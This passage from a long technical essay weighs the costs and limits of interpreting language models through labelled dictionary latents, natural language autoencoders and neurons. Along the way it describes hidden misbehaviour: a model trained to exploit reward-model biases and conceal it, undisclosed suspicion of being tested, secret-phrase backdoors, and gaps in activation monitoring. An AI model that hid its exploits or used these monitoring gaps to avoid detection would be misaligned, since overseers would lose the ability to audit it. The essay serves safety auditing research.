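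Skipping the search for examples can't be combined with rules or routing, which need those examples. The savings are also significant only for very wide dictionaries. Collecting examples for 34 million latents at one layer costs about $4,800, so a project that skipped it would give up the better tests to save about 5% of the total cost. For a billion latents at one layer, collecting examples costs more than all the other steps combined, if those run on Haiku 5.5. At that scale, a project could start with output weights and cheap generated tests, and search for real examples only where those tests fail.

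## Does every latent need an explanation?

Most purposes don't require an explanation of every latent. Researchers can explain a random sample, the latents most likely to be interpretable, or only those that come up in an investigation. All three options cost far less than the $87,000 to $11 million estimated for a dictionary of 34 million latents. However, none of them can show that a dictionary has no latent of a particular kind, so the case for explaining every latent is strongest when researchers need to show this.

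### Sampling

Suppose a project explains and tests n randomly chosen latents, and a share p of the explanations turn out to be accurate. The 95% margin of error on that share is about

**1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)**

With a sample of 1,000 latents, the margin of error is at most 3.1 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the size of the dictionary, so the estimate is as precise for a dictionary of 34 million latents as for one of 131,000. Explaining the 1,000 latents and running the 600-judgement test on Haiku 5.5 would cost about $2.60.

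The margin of error accounts only for sampling error. If the test passes 95% of good explanations and 10% of bad ones, a dictionary in which 20% of latents have good explanations will appear to have them for 27%. Sampling more latents won't correct this, but testing each one more thoroughly will.

Benchmarks already score only a sample of latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for comparing dictionaries, scores 1,000 live latents from each dictionary. GPT-4o mini explains each latent and then judges 14 passages, four that activate the latent and ten random ones. This takes about nine minutes per dictionary on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

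The average score over 1,000 latents is precise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on one Gemma dictionary, with different random latents each time. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. When the latents were held fixed, the standard deviation was 0.002. Chanin calculates that two dictionaries' scores must differ by at least 0.016 for a single run of each to distinguish them.

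A precise average can still be uninformative. Because ten of the 14 passages are random, a scorer that always answered "inactive" would get 71% right, so 0.839 is less impressive than it looks. Chanin trained four variants of one type of autoencoder, three times each. Scores on this test differed far more between training runs and checkpoints than between variants. Heap and colleagues found high scores even for models with random weights.

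The sample also leaves out the rarest latents. Karvonen and colleagues look for examples in 2 million tokens, and a latent that is active once in 12 million tokens has a 15% chance of being active in them. A project could instead draw 1,000 latents from each of ten frequency bands. This would cost about $26 on Haiku 5.5, plus the cost of finding examples for the rare latents.

Researchers often use smaller samples in their papers. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per dictionary, which gives a margin of error of up to 10 points. Bricken and colleagues had an annotator rate 162 latents and neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues display 50 random latents for readers to judge. Samples of this size can reveal a large gap, such as the one between latents and neurons, but not a small improvement.

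#### Rare latents that matter

Sampling fails when only a few latents matter. If 10 latents in a dictionary of 34 million were important for safety, a random 1% sample would have about a 10% chance of containing any of them:

**1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096**

A sample of 1,000 latents would have a 0.03% chance of including at least one of the ten. Raising that chance to 95% would require explaining 26% of the dictionary, or about 9 million latents. A 95% chance of including all ten would require explaining 99.5% of it.

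Finding no dangerous latents in a sample is also weak evidence that the dictionary has none. If a project examined 1,000 random latents and none was dangerous, the dictionary could still contain up to about 100,000 dangerous ones, at 95% confidence. If the project examined a random 1% of the latents and none was dangerous, the dictionary could still contain up to about 300. These figures assume that a dangerous latent's explanation would always reveal the danger.

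### Prioritising

A project that wants to find interpretable latents, rather than only estimate how many there are, can try to predict which ones they are before paying to score them. Jedryszek and Crook tested two such filters on the 141 protein-model latents that cost $28.76 to score. They counted a latent as interpretable if the scorer picked the odd one out in at least half of its trials, compared with the fifth expected from guessing, and 17 latents qualified.

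The main filter was stability across training seeds. Jedryszek and Crook compared three dictionaries trained on the same activations with different seeds. They matched each latent in one dictionary to a latent in each of the other two, and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched directions. A latent passed if its average was at least 0.5.

The other filter needs only one dictionary. It keeps a latent if at least half of its active positions fall on the same amino acid.

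| | No filter | Stability | Most common amino acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents scored | 141 | 17 | 25 |
| Interpretable latents found | 17 | 9 | 14 |
| Latents scored per find | 8.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Scoring cost | $28.76 | $2.94 | Not measured |
| Scoring cost per find | $1.69 | $0.33 | Not measured |
| Functional-site latents found | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Selecting latents by stability cut evaluations per find by a factor of 4.4 and cost per find by a factor of 5.2. Cost fell further because the scorer wrote shorter answers about stable latents. The saving is uncertain because there were so few latents, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in requests per find is a factor of 2.2 to 8.5.

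The filter also missed eight of the 17 interpretable latents. Finding them would have required scoring the other 124 latents, or about 15 for each one found. The eight included four of the five interpretable latents that respond to functional sites, the parts of a protein that do chemical work. Three of these four respond to amino acids that bind zinc. The fourth responds to a histidine in the catalytic machinery of kinases, a large family of enzymes. It was active on nine of the 23 histidines of this kind in the data and on no other histidine in those proteins.

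Filtering by stability kept six of the seven interpretable latents that broadly track one amino acid, but only three of the ten that respond to an amino acid in particular contexts. The explanations of these context-dependent latents were also more trustworthy, since their claims about context matched independent annotations in nine of ten cases, compared with two of six testable cases for the simpler latents. A strict stability cutoff would therefore discard many of the latents that a biologist would most want to find.

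The amino-acid filter did better on almost every measure, but Jedryszek and Crook thought of it only after seeing what the scorer responded to in the same 141 latents, so it may partly predict the scorer's behavior. A rule that used only the marked amino acids, and no language model, picked the odd one out 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the scorer. Sixteen of the 17 interpretable latents also passed when this rule replaced the scorer. In trials where the odd one out had the same most common amino acid as the others, the scorer was right only 15% of the time.

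A language-model version of this filter might keep latents that are mostly active on a single token. A simple rule can often explain such latents with almost no compute, so the filter could select the ones that least need a language model to explain them.

The case for stability is also weaker than the saving suggests, because Jedryszek and Crook chose their sample's frequency range after an earlier comparison had found no effect.

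#### Paying for the extra seeds

The 5.2-fold saving leaves out the cost of training the two extra dictionaries. Jedryszek and Crook didn't record that cost, but they think it would probably exceed the $28.76 it took to score every latent in the sample. They estimate that scoring all 2,048 latents in the dictionary would cost about $420, or $43 with the filter, so the extra training might pay for itself at that scale.

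For a language model, whether the filter saves money depends on the scorer. By Ameisen and colleagues' estimate, training a transcoder with 5 million latents on Gemma 2 9B would cost about $10,500 at the current H100 price, so training two more for the filter would cost $21,000. The full job for all 5 million latents costs $13,000 on Haiku 5.5, which is less than the extra training. On Sonnet 5.5 it costs $240,000, and a filter that again kept 12% of the latents would reduce the total to about $50,000, including the extra training, but might miss half of the interpretable latents.

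#### Choosing latents by their effect

Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour may not need the most interpretable latents. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored the interpretability of 1,000 latents from each of 90 dictionaries. They also measured how well each dictionary worked for steering, which means amplifying a latent to push the model's output in a chosen direction. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was about 0.30. In a random pair of these dictionaries, the more interpretable one would be better for steering about 65% of the time.

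Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by an average of 53% over the best earlier output-based selection method. Steering scores no longer correlated with interpretability when only each dictionary's selected latents were used.

This kind of selection needs no explanations and little compute. For a subject model with 50 billion active parameters, running one 32-token prompt for each of 34 million latents would take about 60 H100-hours and cost $165 at the assumed speed. One short prompt may not show what a latent does, so a real project would use several. It could then explain only the latents with large effects. This is safer than ranking latents by interpretability scores from small tests, because those rankings are unstable.

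### Explaining latents on demand

An investigation usually starts with something the subject model did, such as a wrong answer or a refusal, so it needs explanations only for the latents involved. With fewer than 300 active latents per token, a 100-token prompt activates at most 30,000 of the dictionary's 34 million latents, or 0.09%. The full job for all 30,000 would cost about $78 on Haiku 5.5.

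Attribution graphs narrow this down much further. An attribution graph is a map of how the active latents influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the subject model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder and add back whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, as "error nodes". They also hold the model's attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct effect of one latent on another a simple product:

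**effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t**

Most influence is indirect, passing through several latents on the way to the output. To measure it, the researchers take the absolute value of every direct effect and scale the effects entering each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then A² contains the influence along two-step paths, A³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

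**B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I**

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of B for the output tokens show how much each node matters to the model's answer. Pruning keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of this influence, then the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections.

The table shows the effect of different thresholds on one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for. The last column, calculated from the price of the full job on Sonnet 5.5, overstates the cost because some nodes are tokens or errors and one latent can appear at several positions.

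| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness | Cost of explaining every node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | $11.30 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | $6.60 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 | $2.60 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | $1.30 |

At 55 latents per graph, labelling on demand would cost as much as labelling all 34 million latents only after about 620,000 graphs, even if no two graphs shared a latent. Many graphs will share latents, and a project can save each explanation for reuse. The project can also afford to spend more on each latent. An agent like DAFI, at 26 cents per latent, would cost about $14 per graph.

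It makes sense to collect activation examples for every latent in advance, even if explaining and testing are left until later. A project that looked for examples of rare latents only when they came up would have to run the subject model on billions of tokens for each investigation, which would cost about $720 for the 50-billion-parameter model used earlier. Collecting examples for all 34 million latents at one layer costs about $4,800, which is less than the cost of seven such investigations.

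#### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs can miss the part of the computation that matters. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request. Explaining latents can't help there, because the transcoder has no latents for that part of the computation.

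Holding attention fixed causes other gaps. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that a latent that marks the correct option led the model to answer "B", but it didn't show how the model identified that option.

The results also apply to one prompt at a time. In their section of a review of circuit research by several labs, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen point out that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. So an explanation written for one investigation may be of little use in the next, even when the model's output is the same.

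Even a few dozen latents take work to explain well. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated explanations but found human ones more reliable. They also made mistakes themselves, such as thinking a latent represented a sum ending in 5 when it responded to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9.

#### Explanations on request

Neuronpedia labels latents both in advance and on demand. Its page for a latent shows any existing explanations and has a "New Auto-Interp" button for requesting another. The page for one latent in Gemma 2 2B has an explanation about "financial costs and cost-effectiveness" from an older method and the single word "cost" from a newer one.

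The newer method, which Lin (2025) describes in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, also shows the explainer the tokens that follow each latent's strongest activations and the tokens the latent promotes. For one latent, the older explanation was "citation numbers", but the next token was always 8, and the new method produced "say 8". Neuronpedia ran the method in advance for 10 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers and offered it on request for other latents. A project that had already paid to explain every latent with the older method would have had to pay again to improve all the explanations this way.

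On-demand labelling saves less when many people use a small dictionary. Gemma 2 2B's transcoders, with 16,384 latents per layer, have about 426,000 in total, and explaining them all with Haiku 5.5 would cost only $1,100. According to Hanna and colleagues, Neuronpedia's users had generated over 7,000 graphs by the time of the review. At 55 different latents per graph, those would need 385,000 explanations, so it would be simpler to explain every latent in advance.

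#### Relabelling what an analysis selects

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use on-demand labelling to compare two collections of text. They run both collections through Llama 3.3 70B and a dictionary of 65,536 latents, and record which latents are active in each document. For each latent, they then subtract the share of documents that activate it in one collection from the share in the other, which requires no explanations.

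They write new explanations for only the 200 latents with the largest differences, about 0.3% of the dictionary. A language model condenses the explanations into at most ten hypotheses, and another checks each hypothesis against the documents. In one comparison, they found that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models.

The process, including writing the new explanations, used between an eighth and a half as many tokens as having a language model compare the documents directly. Most of the latents already had explanations, but Jiang and colleagues rewrote those of the selected latents because some of the existing explanations were bad. An investigation may therefore still need to explain its latents again, even if every latent already has an explanation.

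### Finding latents that nobody has explained

The main objection to on-demand labelling is that nobody can search explanations that haven't been written. If every latent had an explanation, a language model could read them all and list the latents that seem to involve deceiving users. At 30 tokens per explanation, reading 34 million of them would cost about $50 in input tokens at Haiku 5.5's batch price. On-demand labelling reaches a deception-related latent only if an investigation happens to activate it.

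Some of Jiang and colleagues' other methods also depend on existing explanations in this way. To group documents by tone, for example, they first search the explanations to find latents related to tone. To find surprising correlations, they look for latents that often occur together but have dissimilar explanations, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". Finding these correlations doesn't strictly require explaining every latent, because a project could find the correlated pairs first and then explain only the latents in them.

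The usual reply is that researchers can find latents by comparing activations. Neuronpedia users can search its 50 million latents and other directions by explanation, or they can run a piece of text through a model to see which latents activate most strongly, whether or not anyone has explained them.

Contrasting two prompts is more selective. To learn why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes up facts about people, Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as the invented "Michael Batkin". They focused on latents active on at least one prompt in each pair, and found a group of "can't answer" latents that are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. An attribution graph for Michael Jordan alone would have missed these latents, because it shows only active ones.

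Contrast works well when researchers can produce both the behaviour and a similar case without it. They don't need to guess what the latents represent, whereas someone searching explanations needs at least a topic to look for. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue in the introduction to the same review of circuit research that mechanisms inside models are often surprising and can be hard to guess in advance, which favours methods that start from activations.

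But contrast can't find a mechanism that none of the prompts trigger. If a model behaves badly only after a secret phrase and no prompt includes it, the relevant latents may stay inactive in every comparison. Explaining every latent might reveal one of them, since a latent for concealing information could also be active on ordinary stories about liars. Standard explanations also need activating examples, though, so a latent that responds only to the secret phrase would probably look dead during collection. An explanation based on its output weights would still be possible.

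Explanations can be missing for other reasons. Jiang and colleagues found explanations for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in the dictionary they used, and suggest that this may be because Goodfire, which released it, had removed many harmful features. Someone searching that dictionary for dangerous behaviour could find nothing for that reason alone.

#### A cheap index of the whole dictionary

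Searching doesn't require the full job for every latent. Writing untested explanations for 34 million latents would cost about $8,200 on Haiku 5.5. Collection at one layer would bring the total to $13,000, compared with $92,000 for collection and the full job. Researchers could then test explanations as searches turned them up. If a search wrongly flagged 0.1% of the dictionary, they would have 34,000 latents to check, which would cost about $1,600 with the full job on Sonnet 5.5.

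Testing the latents that a search returns exposes false positives, but not the latents the search missed because their explanations were poor. Testing a random sample can show roughly how often explanations are wrong overall, but the sample would probably contain none of the dangerous latents, and their explanations may be worse than average.

Suppose there are again ten dangerous latents, and each has an independent 80% chance of getting an explanation that lets the search find it. Searching the whole dictionary would almost certainly find at least one, while searching a 1% sample would have an 8% chance of doing so. However, the full search would find all ten only 11% of the time. Full coverage is therefore much better for discovering that a group of related latents exists than for proving that a particular latent is absent.

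## Do newer methods avoid the labelled dictionary?

Two approaches from 2026 do without a dictionary, but both still take compute. The first, natural language autoencoders, trains a model to describe activations in words. This requires one training run per layer, plus about 500 tokens of generated text for every activation that someone wants to read. The second goes back to explaining the model's own neurons. These need no extra training, but the largest open models have tens of millions of them to explain.

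### Turning activations into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the first approach, developed at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the subject model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone.

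In each training step, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation h, and the reconstructor turns each description z into a guess, AR(z). The reconstructor then learns by regression to bring its guesses closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a lower squared error ‖h − AR(z)‖², so descriptions that lead to better guesses than the others for the same activation become more likely.

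The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

**FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)**

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while their FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by fine-tuning both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model reading the passage would be thinking about. Fine-tuning alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable.

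Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code developed by the two copies.

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 is an error of 0.2 to 0.4 on the scale OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionaries. This is about the range calculated earlier for dictionaries with 131,000 to a billion latents. The comparison is loose because the models, layers and activation scaling all differ, but a few paragraphs of text evidently contain much of the information in an activation.

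### What a natural language autoencoder costs

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 H100-hours, or about $1,600 at the current price of $2.74 an hour. This excludes the initial fine-tuning and the summaries used for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't give a figure for the Claude models, but they warn that the whole procedure may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale.

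The autoencoder has no latents, so its training cost doesn't depend on their number. It costs less than labelling a dictionary only if the dictionary has more than about 600,000 live latents. Explaining and testing every latent in one of *Gemma Scope 2*'s 262,000-latent dictionaries would cost about $680 on Haiku 5.5, and Google has already paid to train the dictionary.

Reading is much more expensive. The verbaliser is as large as the subject model and writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing one token's activation takes roughly 500 times as much compute as processing that token. The table compares the two methods at one layer of the 50-billion-parameter subject model used earlier. The training cost is scaled up from Gemma in proportion to model size. The lower reading costs assume the full H100 speed. The higher ones assume a fifth of that speed, which is more realistic for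 generating text.

| | Natural language autoencoder | Dictionary of 34 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before the first reading | $2,900 | $92,000, plus training the dictionary |
| Reading 10,000 tokens | $0.80 to $4 | 1 cent |
| Reading 1 billion tokens | $76,000 to $380,000 | $850 |

By this calculation, the autoencoder is cheaper until someone has read between about 230 million and 1.2 billion activations. An investigator who looks at a few transcripts a day will never read that many, but a developer who wants to monitor every token of a training run would quickly exceed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that use infeasible for the autoencoder, but think sparse autoencoders or simple classifiers might manage it.

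They also call it impractical to read every token of a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The chip time would cost only a few dollars for the model in the table, but the descriptions would total 5 million tokens. Another language model can search or summarise them, for about $0.50 in input tokens on Haiku 5.5. Still, long transcripts are common in audits of production models, so auditors have to choose which parts to read.

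Two things could lower the cost further. The autoencoders seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of one model, so a developer might not need a new one for each release, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't study this carefully. They have also released trained autoencoders for several open models, and anyone who uses those pays only for reading.

Simpler training may be enough for some purposes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their method with a model trained to reproduce the text just before an activation. After both had further training to answer questions about activations, the simpler model often did as well and was cheaper to train. But neither was fully dependable. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%, and the models sometimes confidently made up explanations based on what the question suggested.

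### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, descriptions of the activations showed that the model already treated the user as a Russian speaker before it reached "vodka", the only plausible cue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

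Across five such transcripts, each in a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model switched to it and hardly mentioned any others. The researchers suspected faulty training data and then found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

An investigator using a labelled dictionary might have found this too, since a latent for Russian would presumably have been active. The descriptions have the advantage that nobody had to explain latents first or think of the right question.

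In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that latents for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem. This check still used a dictionary, but only the latents in that one graph needed explanations, which an investigator can generate on demand for a few dollars.

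#### Suspicion that the model doesn't mention

The audit also looked for cases in which the model suspected a test but didn't say so. For each transcript, the researchers generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response, and a grader flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. The grader flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions used as a control, the grader flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

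Nobody can check these results against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed in the expected direction. It rose when they amplified the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they suppressed that representation. Making the prompts more realistic also tended to lower it. They conclude that the measure is useful for comparing evaluations but doesn't give the probability that the model suspects a test.

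Reading 50 tokens costs less than two cents per transcript by the calculation above, but it can miss a lot. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because those statements filled only a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. Reading more tokens would catch more of these cases but also raise more false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag 5% of innocent transcripts with 50 readings each and 39% with 500.

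#### A concept missing from the dictionary

The strongest evidence against relying on a dictionary comes from a model with a planted fault. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the reward models that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

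Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate this model with different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to find that the model had learned that its odd habits matched documented biases. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could do this without seeing any of the training data, and some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text didn't reliably help. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

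Earlier work with the same model found that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder if the autoencoder's training text included the invented documents. A dictionary can evidently miss a concept that the subject model has learned well if the concept is absent from the dictionary's own training text, and more labelling would not fix this. The natural language autoencoder avoids the problem at least partly because it starts as a copy of the subject model and so already contains the knowledge.

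The output of an autoencoder trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general concept, so an auditor may need to train a separate autoencoder for each of several layers. The tool also didn't help the agent find significantly more of the odd habits. When the agent could search only the text that contained the invented documents, it found them almost immediately without access to the model's internals.

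### Descriptions that contain false claims

The descriptions often contain false details. For example, the verbaliser described a passage about Korean historical records as citing a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so longer training seems unlikely to solve the problem.

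Checking the claims takes more work. True claims are more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, but checking ten tokens means generating 5,000 tokens of text to support one reading. Another test deletes a claim and measures whether the reconstruction gets worse. Deleting a true claim worsens it more on average, but the results are too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

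Dictionary labels have an advantage over verbaliser descriptions because a project can test an explanation once, with 600 judgements, and reuse the score whenever the latent is active. A verbaliser produces a new description without a score at each reading, so each description needs its own test.

These checks all test claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the passage. Claims about what the model intends or suspects matter most to an auditor and are much harder to verify. The verbaliser is a large language model, so it could draw its own conclusions from an activation and describe something the subject model never represented. It might also be unable to put some things into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

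### Going back to neurons

Goodfire's recent work starts from a different premise, that the model's own neurons are good enough. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

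Cammarata also started OpenAI's 2023 project to explain GPT-2's neurons, which by its most generous measure found only about 1.7% of them interpretable. The essay attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. It also argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one role and developed others from it. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

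If that is right, short explanations can work for neurons, though some will need to list several branches. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough, because it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single function.

In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% or bottom 3% of its activation range.

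They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these circuits into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which went through three tests:

- Detection gave the 95% accuracy against random text mentioned earlier.
- In simulation, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. This recovered 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired, in the range where the neuron is strongly active.
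- In input synthesis, a model wrote text from the description. It activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The simulation result is the most informative of the three because it measures whether the description captures the information the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Detection against random text is an easier test, but false alarms are less of a problem for neurons than for latents because neurons are active much more often. If a neuron is strongly active on 3% of passages, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of those passages and 95% of the others, 37% of its flags will be correct. For a latent active on 0.01% of passages, only 0.2% of the judge's flags would be correct.

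#### How many neurons would need explaining?

Projects that explain neurons don't have to train a dictionary or run an encoder. The architecture also fixes N, so two teams working on the same model will label the same units, whereas dictionaries trained with different seeds don't have the same units.

But N isn't necessarily small. In most current designs, each neuron has three sets of weights as wide as the residual stream, two that read from it and one that writes to it. If the feed-forward layers hold most of the model's parameters, then

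**number of neurons ≈ total parameters / (3 × width of the residual stream)**

The number of neurons depends on a model's total parameters, including those in experts that a given token doesn't use. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token, has 6.7 million neurons. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters spread over many experts, has about 47 million, which is more than the latents in Anthropic's widest published dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

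The next table gives neuron counts calculated from the models' published designs. The full job covers both poles of every neuron at the Haiku 5.5 price. The agent column assumes 26 cents per neuron, the earlier estimate for DAFI.

| Subject model | Neurons | Full job, Haiku 5.5 | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.3 million | $6,900 | $350,000 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5.3 million | $27,000 | $1.4 million |
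| Kimi K2 | 47 million | $250,000 | $12 million |

A large developer could afford these sums, even for Kimi K2, and would not have to pay to train a dictionary. The cheap full job may not produce descriptions as good as those of Tigges and colleagues, whose agents studied circuits as well as activating passages. An academic group could not afford to run agents on every neuron of even a mid-sized model.

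Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and leaves the details to the companion paper. But the companion paper's sparsity figures all come from the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, so the claim still needs more support.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

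To see whether those figures hold at other sizes, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the same limit as in the Goodfire paper. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

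| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For neurons, it makes more sense to explain everything in advance than to label on demand during an investigation, because each token involves so many of them. Gemma 3 27B needs 286,000 neurons on one token, or about 4,600 per layer, while fewer than 300 latents were active on a token in Anthropic's widest dictionary. Explaining and testing the relevant pole of all 286,000 neurons would cost about $740 on Haiku 5.5, and explaining both poles of every neuron in the model would cost only about nine times as much.

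However, an investigation may not need all of those neurons. inneratom-ai credits Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful to the model. Keeping the whole model's loss low on ordinary text is a much stricter requirement than tracing one answer.

The measurements also don't show whether the neurons have clear meanings. Even if a model uses 286,000 neurons on a token, each could have one obvious function. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the 90% claim.

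Expert neurons may look selective partly because the router sorts the tokens they are measured on. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective when measured on the tokens the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead, so much of the selectivity came from the sorting. It isn't known whether this applies to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

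#### Other evidence on neurons

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap tested the old objection that neurons mix unrelated concepts by examining neurons' outputs rather than what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The neuron that adds "John", described earlier, is a good example.

They also found that a model usually recalls a fact through many neurons, most of which represent something related to it. Each neuron is readable on its own, but an investigator has to read many of them. In practical tests, steering models through neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, which suggests that many explanations would remain valid for a new version.

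There is also a theoretical case for using neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models compress many features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, because compressing them everywhere would create too much noise from interference, and the residual stream needs compression much more. If this is right, explaining every neuron would describe what the feed-forward layers compute, but not what the attention layers do. Researchers might also still want a dictionary or a natural language autoencoder to read the residual stream.

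testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a concern about which prompts researchers test. One of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations, and a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may not stay simple there. Nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the results apply to their unpublished architectures either, though testingthewaters thinks that at least some of the work would transfer.

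### The laboratories change their priorities

Goodfire argues that a complete account of a model is closer than people thought, but two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now tries to solve specific safety problems directly, chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress by experiment.

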